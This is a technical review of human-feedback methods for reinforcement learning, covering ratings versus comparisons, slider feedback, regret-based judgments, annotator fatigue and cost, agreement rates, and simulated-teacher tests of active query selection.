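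They tested both methods on 100 ratings per task from each of eight people, who could use as many rating classes as they liked and used from 4 to 12. Agents trained with the new method learned faster and reached higher rewards on both robots. How well a feedback format performs thus depends partly on the algorithm, and White and colleagues' results may understate what ratings can do. The eight participants reported a low workload, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they did not try giving comparisons.

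### Seconds per answer and seconds per pair

White and colleagues conclude from their timings that a comparison takes 62% longer than a rating, but a comparison covers two clips. At 14.03 ratings per minute, rating two clips takes about 8.6 seconds, while comparing them takes about 6.9. Comparing was therefore about 1.2 times as fast, a smaller advantage than in the crowd tasks on Mechanical Turk.

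On Cheetah, however, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, so rating both clips was quicker than comparing them. White and colleagues attribute this to pairs of clips that looked very similar. Speed also depends on practice and the interface. Christiano and colleagues' contractors, who compared hundreds or thousands of pairs and could answer with the arrow keys, took about as long per comparison as White and colleagues' novices took per rating.

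A two-class scale is also very coarse. Two ratings order a pair of clips only if one is rated good and the other bad, which happens for at most half of randomly chosen pairs. If each rating were used only once, ordering a pair would take at least four ratings on average, or 17 seconds. If ratings are reused, an even split of 421 ratings puts about 210 good clips above 211 bad ones. This orders about 44,000 pairs but leaves the clips within each group unordered.

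The study probably put ratings at a disadvantage by using only two classes. In an earlier test, one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using between two and eight classes, and the agents learned better with three to seven than with two or eight. That fits the psychology experiments, in which people could use only a handful of labels reliably. However, the test involved only one expert rater and three runs per setting.

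### Moving a slider between two behaviours

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues tested graded comparisons with a robot that serves drinks. Participants watched two videos of possible movements and moved a slider towards the one they preferred, moving it further if their preference was stronger. Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), also treats the slider as a more detailed form of pairwise comparison.

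Wilde and colleagues assume that the slider position ψ, which runs from −1 to 1, is proportional to the difference in reward between movements P and Q:

$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

δ is the largest difference between any two movements, and α is the fraction of δ at which the person pushes the slider all the way to the end. For larger differences, ψ stays at 1 or −1. If δ is 10 and two movements differ by 4, a person with an α of 1 sets the slider to 0.4, while a person with an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.8. People therefore use the slider differently, a problem that plain comparisons avoid, and the system has to estimate α along with the rewards.

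The researchers ran two experiments, with 18 and 14 people. Each person answered ten questions by choosing the first movement, the second, or "about equal". They also answered ten with the slider, or 20 in the first experiment, which tested two ways of picking the slider questions. The system learned a separate reward function from each set of ten and showed the person the movement that each function ranked highest. The results differed by measure:

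| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting ten further slider answers | Slider better (p < 0.001) |
| How well the chosen movement fitted the person's preferences | No significant difference |
| How easy the questions were | Plain choice easier (p < 0.01) |
| How well the person could express a preference | No significant difference |

The first measure is biased towards the slider because the answers to be predicted were also slider answers. As in Bansal and colleagues' test of chatbot answers, each format tends to look better when it is also used for judging. The second measure is closer to what a user cares about, and on it ten slider answers brought no detectable improvement.

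Wilde and colleagues' simulations may explain this. After 20 well-chosen questions in a driving task, plain choices led to a route with 97% of the best possible reward, and slider answers led to the best route. The slider gave a more accurate reward function, but the extra accuracy could improve the route only slightly. It might help more in a harder task, or when an agent has to use the same reward function in many situations.

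People also used the slider imprecisely, even though they had written down their preferences beforehand to help them stay consistent. The researchers estimated from pilot trials that the noise had a standard deviation of 0.35, so someone who meant to set the slider to 0.5 would land outside the range from 0.15 to 0.85 about a third of the time. The slider had 21 positions, far more than people could use at that level of noise. Some of the noise may come from the model, though, because people may not move a slider in proportion to reward.

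### What people judge when they compare clips

The standard formula assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in a simple driving game and tried to make people's answers fit it better. The vehicle in the game loses one point per move, gains one for a coin and 50 for reaching its goal, and loses 50 if it hits a sheep.

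Suppose the goal is six moves away. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves towards it and scores −3. In the other, it makes three moves in the opposite direction, picks up a coin on the last one and scores −2. The second clip has the higher sum of rewards, but the first vehicle can still finish with 44 points and the second with only 39. Regret is the number of points a clip's moves lose compared with the best possible play. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 5, so a person who judges by regret prefers the first.

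The researchers taught everyone the game's scoring, then tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other. They displayed each clip's sum or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The control groups had no such help. This table gives the share of answers that matched each rule:

| Method | Rule | People steered / in control group | Match in control group | Match when steered |
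|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Sum of rewards | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Sum of rewards | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, answering in another | Sum of rewards | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | Sum of rewards | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
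| | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The control groups' results may be the most important ones for preference-based reinforcement learning. Without any steering, people's answers fitted regret better than the sum of rewards in every experiment. People seem to judge whether the vehicle is driving sensibly, including where it is heading, while the usual algorithm assumes that they add up the rewards within the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling people to judge only events visible in the clip.

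Showing people the number had a large effect, but developers can't do this because it depends on the true reward, which nobody knows. Training people is feasible and worked nearly as well. Changing the wording of the question takes the least effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with the sum of rewards by about ten points, but asking about "better decision-making" had no measurable effect on agreement with regret.

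Training people to use regret improved both agreement and the resulting reward function. Training them to use the sum of rewards also improved agreement but produced poor reward functions, probably because most of the clips were three moves long. Adding two points to every move leaves the difference between two such clips unchanged, but it turns a penalty of one point per move into a gain of one, so the vehicle has no reason to finish. People's answers can rule out this error only if some clips end early, and few did.

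The effects are large, but the groups were small and selected. The researchers discarded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment for failing tests of attention or understanding. In the training experiment, they discarded nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 who learned to calculate regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The significance tests also treat each answer as a separate observation, although ten people gave about 500 answers, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

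### Measuring preferences or shaping them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods don't change what people want, only how they turn it into a choice. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same scoring and the researchers could check the learned reward function against it. Outside a game there is no known reward to check against, so if trained annotators give more consistent answers, a developer can't tell whether they are expressing their own preferences more clearly or repeating what they learned in training.

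After the training experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 for never to 7 for always. Those taught regret averaged 6.3, while those taught the sum of rewards averaged only 4.2. The second group often disagreed with the rule but still followed it in three quarters of their answers. This gives some reason for concern, because their answers suited the algorithm better but reflected their own judgment less.

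In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, one question was meant to make people consider how well a path turned out, including luck. It did little to achieve this, but it made their answers fit regret significantly better.

Any wording of the question directs attention to something, as does information on the screen, so a developer can't avoid this problem by leaving the wording unchanged. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's true total reward to help them with close pairs. It reports that for some pairs most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy. Even so, the large effect of displaying numbers in the driving game suggests that showing the totals brings people's answers closer to the true reward.

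### Fatigue, skipped questions and long sessions

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that comparing can be exhausting. The study asked ten adults with paralysis how fast a robot helping to prepare a meal should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Participants gave their preferences by filling in a questionnaire, comparing pairs of robot settings on video, and describing their reactions in their own words, which a language model turned into rules for the robot. The order of the three methods varied.

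The questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average and the free description 6 minutes 16 seconds. The full comparison task required 153 answers, but participants had completed only about 41, or one every 44 seconds, when the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Participants also reported a much higher workload for comparing than for describing. One person who described their reactions straight after comparing was still so tired that their ratings raised the average effort and frustration scores for describing.

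The study was a hard test for comparisons because the researchers asked about every possible pair. They did this to avoid assuming that preferences are transitive, but a system that chose its questions could have asked fewer. The questionnaire was also easier than rating behaviour, since participants selected the speed or distance they wanted. That method works when a robot has three adjustable settings that a person can name, but it would not work for teaching a movement such as a backflip.

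Other researchers design their studies to limit fatigue but do not measure it. *CRED* (2026), a study of robot arms and navigation, asked only six questions per task and limited the number of methods each person tried. *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025) kept its clips to about four seconds. These precautions make sense, but because of them the studies provide little evidence about people who compare clips for hours.

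Comparing groups of clips may be less tedious. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a display that clusters an agent's behaviours by similarity. The user assembles two groups from these clusters and says which is better. In a test with expert users, this produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs for the same length of time. But as with rankings, many of those preferences follow from a single judgment, so each one probably carries less information than a separate comparison.

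Skipped questions are another sign of difficulty. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment, the control group answered "can't tell" to 27 of 500 pairs, while people who had learned regret did so for nine pairs and people who had learned the sum of rewards for only three. A definite rule makes it easier to answer, whether or not the person agrees with it. But among people who trained in one game and answered in another, those who had learned regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, against 1.2 for those who had learned the simpler sum. The researchers think fatigue may explain why that training failed, although 2.4 is still close to "very easy".

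Some evidence suggests that people's scoring changes during a session. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people scored an agent in real time as it played three simple games. When the agent did nearly the same thing at different moments, the same person often gave it very different scores. Slow reactions may explain some of the difference, since a real-time score can arrive after the event it refers to.

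None of these studies measured whether comparisons become less consistent as people tire. White and colleagues list the effect of attention and fatigue on ratings as an open problem, and the same question applies to comparisons. At their participants' speed, a test that repeated ten of the first pairs at the end of a half-hour session would take just over a minute.

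## Records of what collecting comparisons has cost

A simulated robot can learn one movement from half an hour of people's answers, but a commercial product has to handle far more. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, calls comparisons and other human feedback "limited and not very scalable" but gives no costs. Developers have bought or gathered comparisons in bulk since about 2019, and their records help to test this common complaint.

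That could mean four things. An agent that keeps improving produces more and more behaviour to compare. Each new task may need its own comparisons. Users may want different things, so one person's answers are of little use to another. Or the material may be so long or specialised that an expert needs several minutes for each judgment. The records show no limit on the total number of comparisons people can supply. New models and tasks do keep requiring new comparisons, though, and these are harder to collect when the material is long or when one person has to give all the answers.

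### Comparisons by the million

The largest collections come from volunteers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that the voting website of the same name collected about 240,000 votes in its first nine months. The public log used in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) contains 1,799,991 votes up to August 2024. *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, a funding announcement by LMArena, the company that runs the site, reports 50 million votes between May 2025 and January 2026. The company released only about 145,000 comparisons in that time, so outside researchers can use very few of those votes.

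Paid annotators have also made comparisons on a large scale. Meta collected over a million in 14 weekly batches for the model described in *Llama 2* (2023), or more than 70,000 a week. Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid annotators $28 to $90 an hour and released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from five countries (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's collection of 40,476 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five people.

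The table adds four more collections. *3D Arena* (2025) gathered votes on computer-generated 3D objects. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected experts' comparisons of long research reports. The figures for PRISM and Anthropic's HH come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Collection | Judgments | People | Average per person |
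|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | 240,000 | 90,000 | 2.7 |
| 3D Arena | 123,243 | 8,096 | 15 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 121,000–202,000 | 6,400 | 19–32 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 |
| Research reports | 16,953 | 16 | 1,060 |
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 |

Most of these collections are large because many people each gave a few answers. Half of 3D Arena's users cast eight votes or fewer, and only 3.7% cast more than 50.

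The reported number of comparisons in Community Alignment may understate the dataset's size. Annotators chose the best of four answers at each turn of a conversation, and the typical annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations of two to four turns, so each "comparison" seems to be one choice among four. Each choice implies three pairwise preferences, one over each rejected answer, which would bring the dataset's total to about 700,000.

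### New models and new tasks

A company has to keep buying comparisons as its models change. Lambert says comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each model's writing has its own patterns. A small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches for about six weeks. Buyers discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

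Choosing between two answers is also harder when the models are better. As Meta's models improved, annotators much more often rated one answer only negligibly better than the other or said they were unsure.

Testing new models also requires new comparisons each time. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) argues that voting sites "cannot scale" to testing during development, because every data point needs a human vote. Alibaba's site for image generators, for example, requires at least 10,000 comparisons per model before it reports a result. Even if every vote included the new model, collecting 10,000 would have taken at least five days in early 2024, when Chatbot Arena received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. At LMArena's later rate of roughly 200,000 a day, it would take just over an hour, but a small team without that traffic would still have to wait.

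New tasks require different annotators as well as more answers. For NVIDIA's collection, vendors recruited people with science degrees, experienced programmers and fluent speakers of 13 languages. Even so, only about 90 of the 8,857 programming pairs (1%) involve Bash, a language for system commands. A chatbot's reward model can apply some of what it learns from Python to Bash, so not every task needs a full set of comparisons. The simulated robots in Christiano and colleagues' experiments shared no such learning, and each needed its own 700 comparisons.

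### Long and specialised material

Lv and colleagues asked experts to read two research reports in full, reread them side by side and then choose one. They advised the experts to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, at least 120 times as long as Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on a pair of video clips. To limit fatigue, they let each expert judge at most 30 pairs a day.

Three judgments on each of 5,651 pairs make 16,953 judgments, or 2,800 to 4,200 hours of reading. Split evenly, the work would take each of the 16 experts at least 35 days. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a market-research profile of Arena, says the recruitment company Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs. At those prices, the reading would cost $170,000 to $850,000, or $30 to $150 per pair. Lv and colleagues may have paid much less, since they promised only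 to exceed the local minimum wage.

Ordinary chatbot answers are far cheaper to judge. Du's annotators took 45 seconds per choice, which would cost between 35 cents and $1.13 at Community Alignment's wages. But chatbot conversations are getting longer too. An average pair in NVIDIA's 2025 collection, including the earlier conversation, has about 6,000 characters, up from 3,700 in the previous version. The average 2025 pair is about 1,000 words and takes about four minutes to read.

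Websites and programs take time to try out. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI, keeping only those where users had spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. In total, users spent between 114 and 1,143 hours on these comparisons.

Comparisons may still be the cheapest form of expert feedback on such material. Lv and colleagues chose them because experts would otherwise have had to write separate marking criteria for every question. They used the comparisons to train a model that writes the criteria, so that new questions would not each need an expert.

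### What disagreement adds to the price

People who judge the same pair often disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) measured agreement on choices among four texts, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured it on choices between two summaries. The table lists their results with those of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and Lv and colleagues. The last column corrects for chance as kappa does, treating the last four rows as choices between two options.

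| Who was compared | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other, 2019 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with hired annotators, 2019 | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Hired annotators with each other, 2020 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Annotators who produced training data, 2022 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Separate annotators hired without a screening test, 2022 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Experts on research reports, 2026 | 71.4% | 0.43 |

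Annotators still disagree even when they are carefully selected and better qualified. The experts who compared reports all had at least a master's degree and had passed a test on 20 practice pairs. Lv and colleagues deliberately made the comparisons harder by keeping only the two best reports on each question.

NVIDIA's collection has a much higher agreement score, 0.89, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgments on each pair and discarding pairs with large disagreements. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping only those three would produce perfect agreement.

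We can use the corrected figures to work out how many votes a reliable label needs. Suppose that all pairs are equally difficult and that each person independently picks the better option with probability p. If κ is the agreement corrected for chance, then

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

For the research reports, κ is 0.43 and p is about 0.83, so a majority of three experts would be right 92% of the time and a majority of five 96%. The experts agreed more about law (κ = 0.50) than about the arts (κ = 0.35), so reaching 95% accuracy would take five votes per pair for law and seven for the arts.

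Discarded answers add to the work of collecting comparisons. *RSI Arena* (2026) collected 1,685 votes from volunteers in four days, partly at a conference. After the organisers removed their own votes and unreliable ones, 1,291 remained, and volunteers picked a winner in only 1,003 of those. Each usable choice therefore took about 1.7 votes.

### Is agreement a ceiling?

Lv and colleagues treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on those experts' labels. Their model matched the experts' majority choice on 65.7% of test pairs, which would be close to that bound.

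Whether the limit is real depends on why the experts disagreed. If one report in every pair was better and the experts occasionally picked the wrong one, a perfect model would match the majority of three experts 92% of the time, and Lv and colleagues' model would fall well short of that. If instead 43% of the pairs were obvious and the experts chose at random on the other 57%, they would still agree 71.4% of the time, but no model could match the majority more often than that.

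Three votes per pair can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict that the experts will be unanimous on 57% of pairs, close to the actual 57.8%. More votes on the same pairs could distinguish them. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts, so it could be used to run such a test on chatbot answers.

In the 2020 experiment on summaries, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from comparisons on which people chose at random, voting would not have raised agreement. If it all came from independent mistakes, and researchers made them as often as annotators, agreement would have risen to 78%. Most of the disagreement about summaries therefore looks like error that voting can reduce, and 71.4% may be too low a ceiling for the reports. Researchers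 who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, though some may have given way to their colleagues.

Even when voting works, it may not be the best way to spend a training budget. When p is 0.83, the majority of three votes on one pair gives about 0.6 bits of information about which option is better. Single votes on three different pairs give about 1.0 bit in total, and the reward model can average out errors across pairs. Repeated votes are more useful for test sets, where each label has to be right, and for measuring how much people disagree.

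### Users who want different things

Voting treats a minority's answers as mistakes, even when the minority wants something different. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, asking each to choose among four answers to 20 everyday prompts. Some answers contrasted traditional values with secular ones, and others contrasted physical and economic security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

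That figure may exaggerate how badly one model would serve everyone. The options always included an ordinary answer from the language model Llama 3.3, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random picking in either country. Zhang and colleagues left those selections out of the main analysis because the ordinary answer made the mix of values among the options uneven.

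Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the answers being compared are all alike. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from one model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then trained models on each type of set, with another language model choosing the answers that best fitted a given value. Training on the usual sets hardly changed the models' behaviour, but models trained on the diverse sets beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

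Learning each user's preferences separately would require a very large number of comparisons. If a million users each made 67, as the typical Community Alignment annotator did, they would make 67 million in total, more than LMArena collected in eight months. Each user would need about 50 minutes at Du's rate of 45 seconds per choice. That is possible in principle, but few of 3D Arena's volunteers gave that many answers.

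### A company and a household

Suppose a company with 10 million users buys a million comparisons, as many as Meta used for Llama 2. Suppose also that one person teaches a home robot ten tasks with 700 comparisons each, the number used for a simulated robot, for a total of 7,000. Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' study took about four seconds per comparison, while the adults with paralysis in Shankar and colleagues' study took 44 seconds.

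| | Chatbot company | Robot owner |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000,000 | 7,000 |
| Time per comparison | 45 seconds | 4–44 seconds |
| Total time | 12,500 hours | 8–86 hours |
| Time divided by number of users | 4.5 seconds | 8–86 hours |
| Cost per user at $28–90 an hour | 4–11 cents | $220–7,700 |

The robot owner answers less than 1% as many questions as the company's annotators, but spends at least 6,000 times as long as they do per user. The company's wage bill of $350,000 to $1.1 million excludes the vendor's charges and the cost of checking answers. Even if each comparison took four minutes, annotators' wages would be at most about 60 cents per user. The company could afford to collect comparisons again for every new model.

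A personal recommender has the same difficulty. Ranking a thousand films would take 8,530 comparisons, or more than nine hours at four seconds each. The median user of 3D Arena gave only eight answers, which can distinguish at most 256 patterns of taste.

Like the chatbot company, a robot maker could spread much of the cost by buying comparisons for tasks that every household wants done the same way. The owner would then answer only the questions on which homes differ, such as how close the robot should come to a person. Paying more annotators or taking a majority vote wouldn't help with those questions, so an owner who answered inconsistently would have to answer them again.

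## Simulated-teacher tests of asking fewer and better questions

A robot owner who has to answer every question alone would save hours if the robot could learn from fewer answers. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, mostly by choosing questions more carefully or by drawing more than one comparison from each answer. They usually test them on simulated teachers instead of people.

### Why a program answers the questions

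Researchers use simulated teachers mainly because experiments need so many answers. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one method on ten robot tasks, with 10 or 15 training runs per task and a limit of 500 to 10,000 comparisons per run. At those limits, the runs would use 365,000 comparisons, or about 400 hours of a person's time at four seconds each, and the methods it was compared with needed answers too. A program answers instantly, and because it works from a known reward, researchers can also measure how well the finished agent does.

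Earlier simulated teachers, such as Christiano and colleagues', never made mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues, in *B-Pref* (2021), thought this unrealistic and built a benchmark whose teachers have human-like flaws. For each pair of segments, their program goes through four steps:

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold, it skips the query.
2. If the two totals are closer than a second threshold, it calls a tie.
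3. Otherwise it picks a segment, either always the better one or at random with the chances given by the Bradley–Terry model.
4. With a set probability, it reports the opposite of its choice.

A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of a segment in step 3. Each time step back from the end multiplies the weight by 0.9, so a reward ten time steps before the last counts 35% as much as one on the last. Lee and colleagues compared a perfect teacher with five others that each had one flaw, to see each flaw's effect separately.

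B-Pref tested two algorithms, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method and PEBBLE, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE first lets the agent practise varied behaviour without any reward, so that early queries show more than random twitching. It also recalculates the rewards for all past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from teachers that skipped queries or called ties, and on the four-legged robot these teachers were more useful than a perfect teacher that always had to choose. But both often did badly when the teacher gave wrong answers, whether by reversing 10% of its choices or by choosing at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

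A 10% error rate is fairly low for people. Workers in Shah and colleagues' tasks got between 6% and 40% of comparisons wrong. The simulated teacher also reverses obvious choices as often as close ones, while people err mostly on near-ties. B-Pref therefore shows that these algorithms are sensitive to errors, but the effect could be much larger or smaller with real people.

### Disagreement and expected information gain

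Active query selection chooses, from a large pool of possible pairs, the ones whose answers should improve the reward model most. The usual method, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, is to train several reward models and pick the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

If M models predict chances p_1 to p_M that the person will pick the first segment, with an average of p̄, their disagreement is the variance

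$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

A second criterion, expected information gain, estimates how many bits the answer will provide about which reward function is right. Let H(p) be the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer that has probability p of going one way. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The gain is then

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

The first term measures how unsure the system is about the person's answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the reward functions they might have. Subtracting the second from the first removes the uncertainty that comes from the person's own hesitation, which no reward model could predict.

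Suppose a robot carries coffee across a kitchen, and three reward functions still fit its owner's answers. One rewards only speed, one rewards speed and distance from people equally, and one rewards only distance. They are equally likely to be right. The robot can ask one of two questions. In query 1, the first clip scores 1.4 points higher on speed than the second but 1.4 points lower on distance. In query 2, the first clip scores 4.6 points higher on speed, and the distances are the same. The Bradley–Terry formula gives these chances that the owner picks the first clip:

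| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 80% | 99% |
| Speed and distance | 50% | 99% |
| Distance only | 20% | 50% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 83% |
| Disagreement | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| Uncertainty of the average prediction | 1.00 bit | 0.67 bits |
| Owner's own uncertainty, on average | 0.81 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.19 bits | 0.28 bits |

Disagreement favours query 1, which sets speed against distance, while information gain favours query 2 because its answer is less noisy. The probability that only distance matters rises from 33% to 96% if the owner picks the slower clip in query 2, and falls to 20% if the owner picks the faster one. No answer to query 1 would be as decisive, because an owner who values both features equally would answer it at random.

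### Why uncertain pairs are often hard to judge

A third rule, entropy sampling, picks the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. It cannot distinguish a pair on which the models' predictions conflict from one that they all predict to be a tie. Two identical clips would get the highest possible score, although comparing them would provide no information. Sampling by disagreement avoids this mistake but still tends to select pairs with small gaps in reward, where a modest change in the reward model can reverse the prediction.

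Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs on the four-legged robot, using a teacher that could call ties. Disagreement and entropy sampling both led to more ties than random sampling but produced better agents. Choosing pairs to cover as many different behaviours as possible did no better than random sampling and took longer to compute.

A simulated teacher can call a tie as easily as it gives any other answer. People slow down on close pairs, as White and colleagues found with similar-looking clips of the running robot, and make more mistakes on them. A method that halves the number of questions may therefore save people much less than half the work.

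Information gain partly corrects for this. In the coffee example, an owner would choose the clip that suits their own reward function 70% of the time in query 1 and 83% in query 2, counting indifference as a 50% chance. *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and others, introduced this use of information gain. However, the method uses the choice formula to estimate how easy a question is, and the formula assumes that people notice large gaps. A fluent answer with one serious hidden error would count as an easy case, though Xing's work on attention suggests that people may miss the error.

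### Does choosing questions beat asking at random?

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared chosen and random questions for five ways of representing uncertainty. Their own method describes the plausible settings of a single network by a bell-shaped distribution over 200 numbers, which it updates after every answer. It can then draw as many reward models as it needs from this distribution, without training several networks. The method took about a fifth as long as training an ensemble of five networks, which would matter to a person waiting for the next question.

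On each of 12 simulated control tasks, the methods received eight answers to start with and then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. The simulated teacher made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of pairs. Zhou and Biyik measured how quickly each reward model learned to predict answers to new questions. This table shows how much that score changed when information gain selected the questions:

| Method | Change compared with random questions | p |
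|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the network's last layer | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Zhou and Biyik's method | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions helped the ensemble most and made no significant difference to the new method. With chosen questions, the new method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so even with random questions it must have scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with chosen ones. In this test, learning more from each answer raised scores more than asking better questions did. When Zhou and Biyik selected questions by disagreement or entropy instead, their method did no better than with random questions.

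Zhou and Biyik also trained agents on the finished reward models. The agents performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model, so the better predictions didn't clearly improve their behaviour. When the researchers replaced the program's answers with crowdsourced preferences from real people, none of the five methods gained from choosing its questions. They attribute this to mixing the answers of people with different preferences, which their method isn't designed to handle. Another possible explanation is that people's errors don't follow the formula that generated the simulated answers.

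### Asking only about what affects the agent's choices

Reducing disagreement between reward models does not always help the agent. If two actions both end in failure, a good agent would choose neither, so asking which failure is worse would reduce the disagreement without helping the agent. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for disagreement about long-term value, the total reward an agent can expect from a point onwards.

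Their system trains a value function for each reward model and chooses the two trajectories (longer records of behaviour) that maximise

$$\big|\,[V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)]-[V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)]\,\big|$$

where V_i and V_j are two of the value functions. If V_i gives the trajectories values of 10 and 4, while V_j gives them 5 and 9, the score is |5 − (−5)| = 10, and the functions favour different trajectories. If V_j gives them 5 and −1 instead, the score is zero, because both functions put the first trajectory ahead by 6. The disagreement about its absolute value has no bearing on the choice.

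An OPRIDE agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and does not practise. With only ten simulated answers per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, compared with 57.0 for the best alternative and 30.4 for a method that selects queries by disagreement. Averaging all 24 tasks that Yang and colleagues report gives 61.3, 52.5 and 32.9 respectively.

OPRIDE also gives future rewards less weight wherever the value estimates vary widely, so that the agent doesn't pursue rewards that may be errors. To isolate the effect of the questions, Yang and colleagues kept this adjustment and changed only how the system chose what to ask. Across seven tasks, the average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen by disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE's own rule. Without two of the tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, OPRIDE's lead over random questions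 falls from 25 points to 13.

In B-Pref, choosing queries on which the reward models disagreed worked better than choosing them at random, but the budget was 1,000 or 2,000 queries. After fewer than ten answers, the models may disagree mostly because they started from different random weights.

Scores on fixed recordings need careful interpretation, because an agent can do well by imitating the recorded behavior. In Yang and colleagues' checks, an agent that received zero reward for everything scored 57.5 on a pushing task, where OPRIDE scored 59.1. On a soccer task, an agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0, compared with OPRIDE's 45.4. The sweeping task is better evidence that the agent learned from the answers, since OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the zero-reward agent scored 29.0.

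OPRIDE is also one of the few methods in this group tested with people. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, and OPRIDE's agents scored highest in all five. In Breakout they averaged 257 points, compared with 154 for the next best method. Yang and colleagues say that OPRIDE chose the pairs these people judged, but not whether people also judged pairs chosen by the competing methods. The result shows that OPRIDE can learn from human answers, but it is weaker evidence that its questions were better.

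### Exploring in order to ask

UBP2 starts without recordings, so it has to produce the behaviour that the teacher will compare. The agent learns to predict what its actions will do and plans by simulating possible futures. It adds a bonus to a plan's expected reward when its models are uncertain about the reward, the movement of objects or the long-term value, so it tries behaviour that is promising or poorly understood.

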